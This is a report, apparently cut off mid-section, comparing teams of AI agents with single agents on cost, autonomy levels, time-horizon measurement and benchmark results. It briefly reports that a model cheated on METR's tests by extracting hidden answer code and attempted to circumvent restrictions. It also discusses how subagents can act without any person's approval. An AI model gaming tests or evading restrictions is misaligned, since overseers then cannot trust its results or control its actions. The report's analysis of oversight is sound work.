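# Teams of AI agents compared with single agents: task completion, autonomy and human oversight

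## What an AI agent is, and when several agents form one system

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a task and proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a program. It then receives the result and proposes the next action, repeating this until it produces an answer. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and offices use them to search records, process documents and answer customers' queries. Many coding products can also start more agents and divide the work among them. Three separate questions about such a team depend on what counts as a single system: whether the team gets more done than one agent, what the extra agents cost, and whether a person can still follow and stop them.

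### One task, step by step

A language model continues a text. It handles the text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words that the software has turned into numbers. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six tokens. Providers charge by the token. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it must resend the whole conversation every time.

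That software is called the harness. *How Claude Code works*, a guide to a coding agent from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the harness as the layer that gives the model its tools and manages the text the model receives. A tool is a function that the harness can run. The model only writes a request in an agreed format. The harness recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.

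Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this process with an instruction to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model's first output is a request to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The second is a request to read auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. Once the harness has added both files to the conversation, the model's third output is a request to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and this time all three pass. The fourth output is only a sentence reporting the repair, and the loop ends because it contains no tool request. If the user had capped the job at two rounds of tool use, it would have stopped just before the edit.

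Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call the three phases of the loop plan, act and observe. They use "plan" to mean that the agent produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person, without implying anything about how the model produces it.

Every round makes the conversation longer. If each round adds about *c* tokens, the *n*th call sends about *nc* tokens, and *n* calls together send about *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. After fifty rounds at 2,000 tokens each, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about 2.55 million. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains that developers can limit the computation by keeping the beginning of the text exactly the same, which lets the provider reuse earlier work. The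 computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

The other limit is the context, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and reuse does not raise it. In March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that this limit was usually around a million tokens and that tests often found better work below 200,000. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

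A person also controls an agent through the harness. Depending on the setting, Claude Code asks for approval before each file edit and shell command, makes file edits without asking, or has a second model screen its actions and block risky ones. The user can interrupt at any point.

### What earlier automation needed

Scripts and office software robots follow steps that someone has set in advance. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) describes tools that operate other programs through their screens, as a clerk would, and cites a definition on which such tools apply if-then-else rules to structured data. According to the paper, about 20 per cent of case types typically account for 80 per cent of all cases, and these are worth automating. The remaining cases are spread over many types. Robots could handle some of the repetitive ones, but people would still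 handle the rest, because those cases occur too rarely to justify writing a program for them.

An agent working in a loop can choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Nobody told the agent in the auth.ts example which lines to change, and nobody could have done so without first seeing the three failures. If a job takes six steps and each step has ten possible outcomes that require different handling, a script covering every case could need up to a million paths. The agent follows only one path, which it works out as it goes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* therefore recommends agents for open-ended problems, where a developer can't predict the number of steps or fix their order in code.

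How well an agent can react to a result depends on how informative the result is. Failing software tests are unusually informative, so Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception. They find that agents struggle most where no quick check exists. Their examples are law, where only a qualified person can judge the output, and long-range planning, where early errors compound over every later step.

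A script still does better than an agent when the steps of a task are known and stable. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script and an agent built for the same job, fetching breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Each report cost 3 US cents by script and almost 19 by agent. The script's decisions about which reports to collect were right 98.9 per cent of the time, and the agent's 96.5 per cent. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none a week later, with the same patients. These results are limited evidence about agents in general, because the portal's layout never changed and the trial therefore did not test adaptability, the reason one would want an agent. The agent also did not have to work out the steps itself, since its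 instructions listed them in order and fixed code did the filtering and downloading. The trial does show how much extra time and money it takes to have a model work through known steps on every visit.

In practice, workflows and agents are mixed. *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which predefined code calls the model at set points, from agents, in which the model's own output directs the process. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree, depending on how much of a task the designers fix before the program runs. Most of the company systems observed for that paper were workflows with a few agent-like steps. Many established office-automation platforms also now offer ready-made blocks that call an agent, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI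 Agent System* (2026).

### Four ways to join agents

Definitions of a team agree that it has more than one agent but differ on how the agents must be connected. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) requires several running models with separate conversations, coordinated through code. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* requires that the agents work together. Reid and colleagues require only that agents can affect what each other does or knows, whether by message or by reading and writing the same files. They also count every running copy as a separate agent, even when all the copies come from one specification, because each has its own context. A team in the ordinary sense needs both a common task and some exchange of messages, files or results.

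*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent system as the agents, their environment, the links between them and the rules of coordination. It distinguishes four arrangements. The job of finding out why a web shop has become slow can illustrate all four. The cause may lie in the database, the network or a recent change to the code.

With independent copies, three agents investigate without contact, and a final step collects their reports. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, this step puts the reports one after another without comparing them. Other designs use a vote.

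In a team with a coordinator, one agent splits the job, sends a subagent to each of the three suspects, reads their results and may send them out again. The subagents don't communicate with one another, so everything passes through the coordinator, which can catch a mistake before it spreads but can also become a bottleneck.

When agents work as peers, none of them directs the others. Each of the three agents reads the others' findings, responds, and revises its own conclusion over several rounds until they agree on a cause.

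In a mixed system, a coordinator still assigns the work and combines the results, but the agent working on the database can send questions directly to the agent working on the code.

The number of communication links and model calls depends on how the agents are arranged. Ten subagents need ten links to their coordinator, whereas ten peers that all exchange messages need 45, since *n* peers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If one agent needs ten model calls for its share of the work, three independent copies need about thirty. If a coordinator sends out three such subagents twice, they need about sixty, plus the coordinator's own calls.

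Deliberate teams of agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but hardly ever connected them by design, except in coding products that start worker agents under a coordinator. In some systems, the model itself creates the team. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, reports that the model can create up to 100 subagents for one job without predefined roles, and can finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. That figure does not measure whether the work is better. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) sorts teams of agents into five patterns and advises developers to begin with the simplest one that could work, because Anthropic had seen development teams choose patterns that sounded sophisticated.

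### The unit of autonomy

The unit of autonomy is the whole system to which a person hands a task and whose conduct a person must oversee, whether it contains one agent or several. Its boundary depends on where the task goes in and the result comes out, and on how much an overseer must be able to see and stop so that nothing done for the task escapes notice. The unit's autonomy level, which is how far it may act without a person, is a separate question.

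The definition treats the whole team as one system because inspecting agents one at a time can miss a failure. Reid and colleagues argue that such a failure need not lie in any one agent. They also want an identifiable person to answer for each agent, which is compatible with this view because one person can answer for a whole team. But finding out which agent did something is different from working out what an overseer should have been watching, and the definition addresses the second question.

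Kim and colleagues do not count a model that criticises its own draft as a team, because it drafts and criticises in one loop with one history. If a developer moves the criticism into a separate loop with its own context, there are two agents. The user still submits one task and receives one text, so the two agents together remain one unit of autonomy.

Sources disagree on whether ten copies of one model that vote on an answer form a multi-agent system. Kim and colleagues class independent copies as one. *Building effective agents* lists voting among the workflows, and the copies hardly qualify under the test that Reid and colleagues propose, since none affects another. Either way, the ten copies and the rule that counts their answers form a single unit, because no single copy delivers the result. What an overseer has to watch depends on whether the copies only answer or also act, because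 a vote can discard wrong answers but cannot recall e-mails that the copies have already sent. The majority can also be wrong. If three copies are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to share its flaws, and voting doesn't help when all three err for the same reason.

The two parts of the definition may conflict when a coordinator uses subagents that the user never sees. The user gives the task only to the coordinator, but the subagents may do most of the reading and editing. In Claude Code, the main conversation receives only their final reports, not their individual actions, so someone who follows that conversation may miss most of what happens. The system therefore has to include the coordinator and everything it has started. Anthropic's own software is inconsistent about this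 boundary. The spending cap covers the subagents, and reaching it stops any still running in the background. The basic usage figure covers only the main loop, so a developer must consult a different field for the total.

Separate agents that share a file store are harder to classify, because the definition does not clearly settle whether they form one system. Willison once had six terminal windows open, with six agents making the same kind of upgrade to six different projects. Each agent was a separate unit with its own task, even though one person had started them all. Willison also quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who ran between three and eight agents at a time, most of them in the same folder. Each had its own job, but one agent's edit could alter the file that another was about to read. By the broad test of mutual effect they formed a multi-agent system, although nobody had given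 them a common task. It seems sensible to treat them as separate units as long as they only interfere with each other's work, and to require their overseer to watch the folder as well as the agents. Once they begin to leave work or instructions for one another in the files, they are communicating through the folder and form one unit, whether or not anybody meant to create it.

### Wider search, thinner messages

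A team's advantages and disadvantages both come from each member having a separate context. Suppose ten subagents each read 150,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report. Together they have read 1.5 million tokens in parallel, more than the roughly one million that a single context could hold. The coordinator's context has grown by only 10,000 tokens, which leaves it plenty of room, but more than 99 per cent of what the subagents read never entered it.

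This matters when the answer depends on facts held by different agents. In the slow web shop, the agent on the database may notice that the trouble begins at two every morning, judge this unimportant, and report that the database is sound. The agent on the code may see that somebody moved a scheduled job to two o'clock, and report that the change looks harmless. A single agent would have had both facts in one conversation, but the coordinator has only two summaries suggesting that nothing is wrong. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which one agent keeps a continuous history that every step can draw on, while a team explores more widely but must compress what it knows into messages, which loses information.

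One would then expect teams to do best on decomposable tasks, whose parts agents can finish separately and combine afterwards, and worst on sequential tasks, where each step depends on the details of the last. The difference is smaller on long tasks, because a single agent keeps its full history only while it fits in its context window. After compaction, it works from a summary it wrote itself, so it can lose details just as agents in a team can. On a large enough task, it is not obvious beforehand which setup will lose a detail that matters.

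## Five levels of autonomy, and the difficulty of rating a team

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for how far an agent may act without a person. Each is named after the role the agent's design leaves to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper defines the user as whoever makes the original request. For a single agent that is normally a person, but inside a team it is often another agent, which makes a team hard to place on the scale.

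### From operator to observer

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who decides | When the agent stops | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user | The user | After each piece of help, since it acts only on request or after approval | Full control of the work |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Both, each for their own share | When it meets an obstacle or the user takes over | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point |
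| 3, consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent, guided by the user's preferences | When it needs advice or missing information | Can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4, approver | The agent | The agent, except on consequential actions | When it cannot get past an obstacle or an action needs approval | Can approve or refuse, and set the conditions for approval in advance |
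| 5, observer | The agent | The agent | When it has finished or the user shuts it down | Activity logs and an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request to help understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. As an operator, the user opens the search engine and chooses the sources, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. As a collaborator, the user corrects the agent's draft plan and does the data analysis, while the agent does the reading. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides whether to skip it.

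At level 3 the agent does nearly all the work, but it asks which parts of the literature to explore further and has the user check its references. Before writing the report, it may also ask what the user wants from the report. A level 4 agent shows its plan without inviting comments, picks its own datasets, and stops when a tool requires a key that only the user can supply. Before writing, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed document and waits for a yes or no. At level 5 the user sends the request and gets back a finished report with code and figures. The user can read the logs along the way or switch the agent off, but cannot redirect it.

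As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the programming agent Devin at level 4. Their examples at level 5, Voyager and The AI Scientist, were both research projects.

### Whether developers can choose the level

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. The economic report example supports this, since the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

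Existing products support the argument to some extent. A user of Claude Code can change one setting to let the same model edit freely instead of asking before every edit. In that case the level of autonomy depends on the setting, so a single rating for Claude Code would mean little.

But the upper levels work as designed only if the agent stops at the right moments. A level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it can do so reliably. Developers can list such actions in advance, but an agent that deletes customer records with an unlisted command has acted at level 5, regardless of its design. Developers also have to enforce these stops. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that the incidents OpenAI reported with its model GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to circumvent restrictions. A harness that cannot proceed without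 an answer is therefore safer than an instruction to ask first.

The way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy fits their argument least well. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, they repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

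Suppose an agent scores 85 per cent alone. With a pass mark of 80 it is at level 5, and with a pass mark of 90 it is at level 4 or lower, although its design is the same. A stronger model in the same harness could also raise the level. The result does reflect design if the harness blocks every edit until somebody approves it, because the agent will then fail the unaided round however good its model is. Otherwise the procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on capability. So the argument seems right that developers can decide the most an agent may do unasked, but they can't decide how well it will work at that limit independently of the model.

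### One axis, three axes or eight

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces them to factory automation in the 1950s and undersea robots in the late 1970s. The best known today is the scale for cars from the engineering society SAE. At level 4 the driver may fall asleep, but only in limited areas or circumstances, and at level 5 a steering wheel is optional (roboticlab.eu, *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*). Almost every such scale rates a system higher the less its operator has to do.

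Porter and colleagues find these levels hard to compare and easy to misuse. A level 3 car has a person ready to take over, but a level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. The car industry now uses terms like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because regulators' definition of level 3 is uncertain. People can also mistake a low level for low risk, even when the system's surroundings change too quickly for its operator to keep it safe.

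The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored an alternative for unmanned vehicles called ALFUS. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, observe that a washing machine needs no one during a wash cycle but is hardly highly autonomous. They therefore rate a vehicle on the complexity of its mission and environment as well as its independence from people. An ant and a robot may be equally independent but differ completely in the complexity of their missions and environments.

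Huang and colleagues think a single combined index is probably too simple. They give three profiles that each add up to 15, listing mission, environment and independence in that order: 5, 5, 5; 2, 5, 8; and 7, 2, 6. The second describes a vehicle that performs simple missions with little human help, while the third describes one that performs demanding missions in easy surroundings. Feng and colleagues' scale covers only the independence axis.

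INSYTE, Porter and colleagues' scheme, has eight axes, each scored from 0 to 5. Two cover how loosely the developers specified what the system should do and how well it adapts. Two cover the breadth and depth of its functions, and two cover the variety and pace of change in its environment. The last two measure independence from intervention and independence from oversight separately. A system that needs no intervention but that the law requires somebody to watch continuously would score 5 on the first of these and 0 on the second. Feng and colleagues' scale could place that system at level 5, alongside one whose logs nobody reads until after an accident.

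This much detail makes systems hard to compare. Six grades on eight axes allow about 1.7 million profiles, and in most pairs each system scores higher on at least one axis, so neither can be called more autonomous overall. A single number is easier to put in a rule or a contract, but it also leaves out how much damage an agent could do. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent that can earn money once its user has clicked "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money unaided.

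ALFUS and INSYTE also handle teams differently. In ALFUS, the number of vehicles and their collaboration add to the complexity of the mission, so a team is not more independent just because it is larger. INSYTE treats connected components that work as a unit as one system, and other agents as part of the environment. A subagent rated on its own would therefore have a more varied environment than the team rated as a whole, because its environment would include the rest of the team.

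### How long a task an agent can finish

The measure that gets the most public attention is about capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time.

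The formula for the curve says that the logarithm of the odds of success equals a constant times the difference between the logarithm of the horizon and the logarithm of the human time. The odds therefore fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and its odds halve with each doubling, it has even odds on a two-hour task, odds of two to one (67 per cent) on a one-hour task, and odds of one to two (33 per cent) on a four-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon, where the odds are four to one, is half an hour.

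*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption behind this curve on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

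The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete in METR's tests. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR also deliberately leaves out long tasks that split easily into independent pieces. This is the most important omission for teams, because one would expect them to do best on such tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

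A model's time horizon also doesn't indicate its autonomy level. METR runs its tests without human input, which corresponds to level 5, but a model with a horizon of several days can still be used at level 1, to complete one line of code at a time.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse on two that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable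 Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from daily work are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent could be left alone with an ordinary job.

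### Why one model had three horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids, and the model did so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

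The estimates are so far apart because the cheating affected the tasks that matter most for the result. Without the flagged attempts, METR had no data for several informative long tasks. If those attempts count as failures, the curve drops below 50 per cent within the range of the tests. If they count as successes, it doesn't reach 50 per cent until a task length far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks, and it regarded none of the three figures as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year of progress at the current rate of doubling.

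This was an extreme case of a general problem. METR (2026) explains that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models solve more of the tasks. The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

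METR mostly uses two general-purpose harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. Triframe uses a small group of subagents for every action: one gives advice, several propose actions in parallel, and several others rate the proposals, after which only the best-rated action goes ahead. METR compared these harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned to their own models, and found no statistically significant difference in either comparison. It resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5 per cent with GPT-5.

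Opus 4.5 showed no visible gain from the option of forming a team, since Claude Code can start subagents and ReAct cannot. Triframe's subagents may have helped GPT-5, but the difference could be chance, and the harnesses also differ in their prompts and editing tools. Tasks that don't split into parts were also a poor test of teamwork. In the same check, Codex ran at a different autonomy level from the one it was designed for. Its developers built it for a user who looks in from time to time, and GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more "if you want", although there was no user to reply.

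### A coordinator that asks and five subagents that do not

Suppose the owner of the slow web shop asks a coordinator to find the cause and fix it. The coordinator starts five subagents. It asks the owner for approval before changing anything in the live shop, so it is at level 4. The subagents don't ask anyone for approval, so each is at level 5. The team is therefore at level 5 if it is rated by its highest member, and at level 4 if it is rated by its lowest.

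The team's level depends on what the subagents can do. If they can only read logs and try out repairs on a copy of the shop, the coordinator still has to ask the owner to approve every change to the live shop. The owner is then an approver, and the team is at level 4. Giving the team the rating of its highest-rated member would exaggerate the team's autonomy.

If the subagents are now allowed to restart servers and edit the live database, the team might make fifteen changes, three by the coordinator with the owner's approval and twelve by the subagents without it. The lowest rating among the members is still 4, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the owner approves every consequential action. Strictly speaking, the team no longer fits any level, because level 4 requires approval for such actions and level 5 leaves the user only logs and an off switch. For the twelve unapproved changes,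 the owner is at most an observer, and an owner who follows only the coordinator's conversation may not see them at all.

Making the subagents ask for approval too does not fully solve this, because a team can be more autonomous than its most autonomous member. The subagents' user is the coordinator, so they ask it for approval. Every member is then at level 4, and the highest and lowest ratings agree. But if the coordinator approves the database edits without consulting the owner, those edits still happen without any person's consent.

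Huang and colleagues faced a similar choice when they combined scores within ALFUS. They usually take a weighted average, but suggest the lower score where one ability depends on another, since a vehicle with poor perception can't carry out a complex manoeuvre however well it plans. An average would put the team in the first two versions of the example at about 4.8, which doesn't help the owner. The lowest score is also wrong, because a single member that can act without asking is enough to take an action out of the owner's control. It makes more sense to check, for each kind of consequential action, whether a person must approve it before it takes effect. If any kind doesn't need approval, the owner should plan for level 5 for those actions.

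### Certificates for agents and for teams

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify autonomy levels. An autonomy certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", an argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue in the same way that a system is safe. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would then run private tests. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would need renewal.

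Feng and colleagues think the certificate could be useful in teams because other agents and developers could read it. A team of only level 1 agents would make no progress, because each would wait for an operator. A team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer, debug or audit. They expect better results from a mixture of levels, or from many level 2 agents. They do not test these predictions, which would help a developer decide which agents to combine, particularly when the agents come from different companies.

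The proposal includes no rule for deriving a team's level from its members' certificates, and the web shop example suggests that no such rule can exist. The same six certificates would fit both a team that needs the owner's approval for every change and one that makes most changes without it. Certifying the whole team would be more informative. The tests could then count only requests that reach a person as involvement, and leave out those that agents grant each other. The certificate would also have to cover every subagent the coordinator can start. That is manageable when developers fix the members in advance, but much harder with a system like Kimi K2.5, whose model creates its own subagents during the job.

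## Web research and mathematical proof: the same model alone and in a team

Web research is easy to divide among agents because one agent can usually look something up without waiting for another's findings. A mathematical proof is much harder to divide, since most steps depend on earlier ones. Teams have beaten single agents at both, though for partly different reasons.

### A coordinator and its searchers

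In 2025 Anthropic published an account of Research, a Claude feature that answers complex questions by searching the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes how a coordinator analyses the user's question, plans a strategy and starts several subagents that search in parallel. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives their number as three to five. The coordinator then combines their findings, and a separate pass adds the citations.

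The design suits questions with many independent parts, such as who sits on the board of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A coordinator can divide the companies among subagents, whereas a single agent has to go through them in turn while its context fills up with pages it no longer needs. The subagents also compress what they find before they report back, and Anthropic writes that "the essence of search is compression".

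On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40, the team would have scored about 76. The subagents used a smaller model than Opus 4, so the test didn't compare exactly the same model alone and in a team, but if anything this put the team at a disadvantage.

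The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent would. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's account, the team used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. The difference matters because Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Tokens, tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent.

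The 2025 result shows that a team can use a lot of extra computing to produce better answers, but not that one agent with the same number of tokens would have done worse. It might have, since a single context fills up, but testing this would require giving a single agent the team's token budget. A better model could also help more than extra tokens. Anthropic gained more by moving to Sonnet 4 than by doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7.

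Anthropic advised against using teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It gave programming as an example, because most programming tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel.

### BrowseComp scores in 2026

A year later, Anthropic was testing its models on BrowseComp both alone and in teams, and publishing the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos 5 answered 88.0 per cent of the questions alone and 93.3 per cent with subagents. The older Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 per cent alone and 88.5 per cent with subagents, according to R&D World (2026).

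In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a team of ten agents scored 93.6 per cent, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. Anthropic ran these tests on a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 and advises readers to rely on the differences between set-ups, not on the scores themselves.

| Model | One agent | Team | Gain in points | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
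| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |
| Opus 5 (pre-release) | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | 33% |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the Mythos 5 team answered about 67 more correctly than the single agent did. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Mythos 5 alone did almost as well as Opus 4.8 in a team, so someone using an Opus 4.8 team could have switched to a single Mythos 5 agent with little loss in accuracy.

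Anthropic tried three kinds of team with Mythos 5. In the simplest, a coordinator with no search tools sent out subagents and waited for all of them to return. The second had three, five or ten peers that all saw the full question and could message each other, and one of them coordinated the work and submitted the answer. In the third, which scored 93.3 per cent, the coordinator could search and keep working while its subagents worked. Those subagents saw only the coordinator's instructions, not the original question, but they could message each other and stayed available for further work.

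The waiting coordinator took the most time and used the most tokens. It can't begin a new round until the slowest subagent has finished, and it starts a new subagent for every part of the job. Anthropic thinks this wastes tokens because each new subagent has to rebuild context, while long-lived agents keep what they have already read.

### What a shorter wait costs

Teams of three peers running Mythos 5 finished 2.2 times faster than one agent. Teams of five and ten both finished 2.7 times faster, though the teams of ten used more tokens than the teams of five. Anthropic calculates these times by converting each agent's tokens into seconds at fixed rates, adding the time its tools took, and measuring the longest chain of work that had to happen in order. This removes the effect of busy servers, but a user's actual wait could differ.

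The speedup was much larger on hard questions than on easy ones. Anthropic called a question easy if earlier Claude models had answered it correctly at least half the time. On a typical easy question, the ten-agent team took 25 per cent longer than one agent (a speedup of 0.8). The team still halved the total time for the easy questions, because it saved so much time on the slowest ones. On hard questions, the typical speedup was 1.6, and the total time fell by a factor of 4.4.

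A team can be slower than a single agent on most questions and still finish the whole set sooner. Suppose a single agent needs 2 minutes for each of nine questions and 60 minutes for a tenth, while a team needs 2.5 minutes for each of the nine and 12 for the tenth. The team finishes all ten in 34.5 minutes, and the single agent takes 78. Someone who mostly asks simple questions would wait longer and pay more with a team.

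With Opus 5, teams of five and ten agents were 5.6 and 5.9 times faster than one agent, respectively. Anthropic now counted the time of the slowest agent in the team instead of the longest chain of work, so these figures do not show that teams had become twice as good at saving time. Cost again rose with the number of agents.

### Limits and spending on BrowseComp

Anthropic did not hold computing equal in these tests, but its token limits make them more informative than the 2025 comparison. Mythos 5 alone could use up to 10 million tokens per question, and each peer in a team could use up to 1 million. A team of ten therefore had the same total allowance as the single agent, and it scored 4.2 points higher. Even the team of three, limited to 3 million tokens in total, scored above the best single agent.

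A larger token allowance therefore can't explain why the peers did better, but higher token use might. An agent that settles on an answer early stops well short of its token limit, even if the answer is wrong. Several agents working on the same question use more tokens before they stop, and one of them may notice the mistake. Anthropic reports that token use rose with the number of agents. The coordinator that scored 93.3 per cent could start any number of subagents, so its team had no fixed total token limit.

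Whenever its context reached 200,000 tokens, the single agent had to replace the older part with a summary, while the coordinator and subagents in the best team never did. Some of the team's gain may come from having more room to keep what its agents have read. A single agent with better summaries or a larger context could partly match that advantage.

ProgramBench, a programming test, gives a rough idea of how well a single agent can do with as many tokens as a team. The agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and has to write code that behaves the same way. A team of five Mythos 5 agents, each with 1 million tokens, scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent with 1 million. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also reports that when a single Mythos 5 agent worked on the same code five times in a row, with a fresh allowance of up to 1 million tokens each time,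 its score rose from 84 to 93 per cent.

One agent gained about 9 points from five sessions, and five agents working at the same time gained about 8. These were separate tests, so the one-point difference means little. But they suggest that the team's main advantage on this task was speed, since it reached a score of 60 per cent 3.2 times sooner than the single agent. The team's gain also shows that programming had become better suited to teams than Anthropic judged it in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives team results only for ProgramBench.

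### Getting stuck on one idea

A single agent working on an open-ended problem may keep refining its first idea when a different one would have worked better. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fork-and-Flush* by having eight copies of an agent work separately on the same programming-contest problem. Their scores stopped improving at levels ranging from 68.3 to 100.0, and much more computing did not close the gaps.

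Cai and colleagues had a language model compare the copies' submissions three at a time and choose which of two was more like the third in its approach. They turned these judgements into a map on which similar submissions lie close together. Most copies stayed in one small region, which the paper calls an idea basin, even though the harness periodically summarised their conversations.

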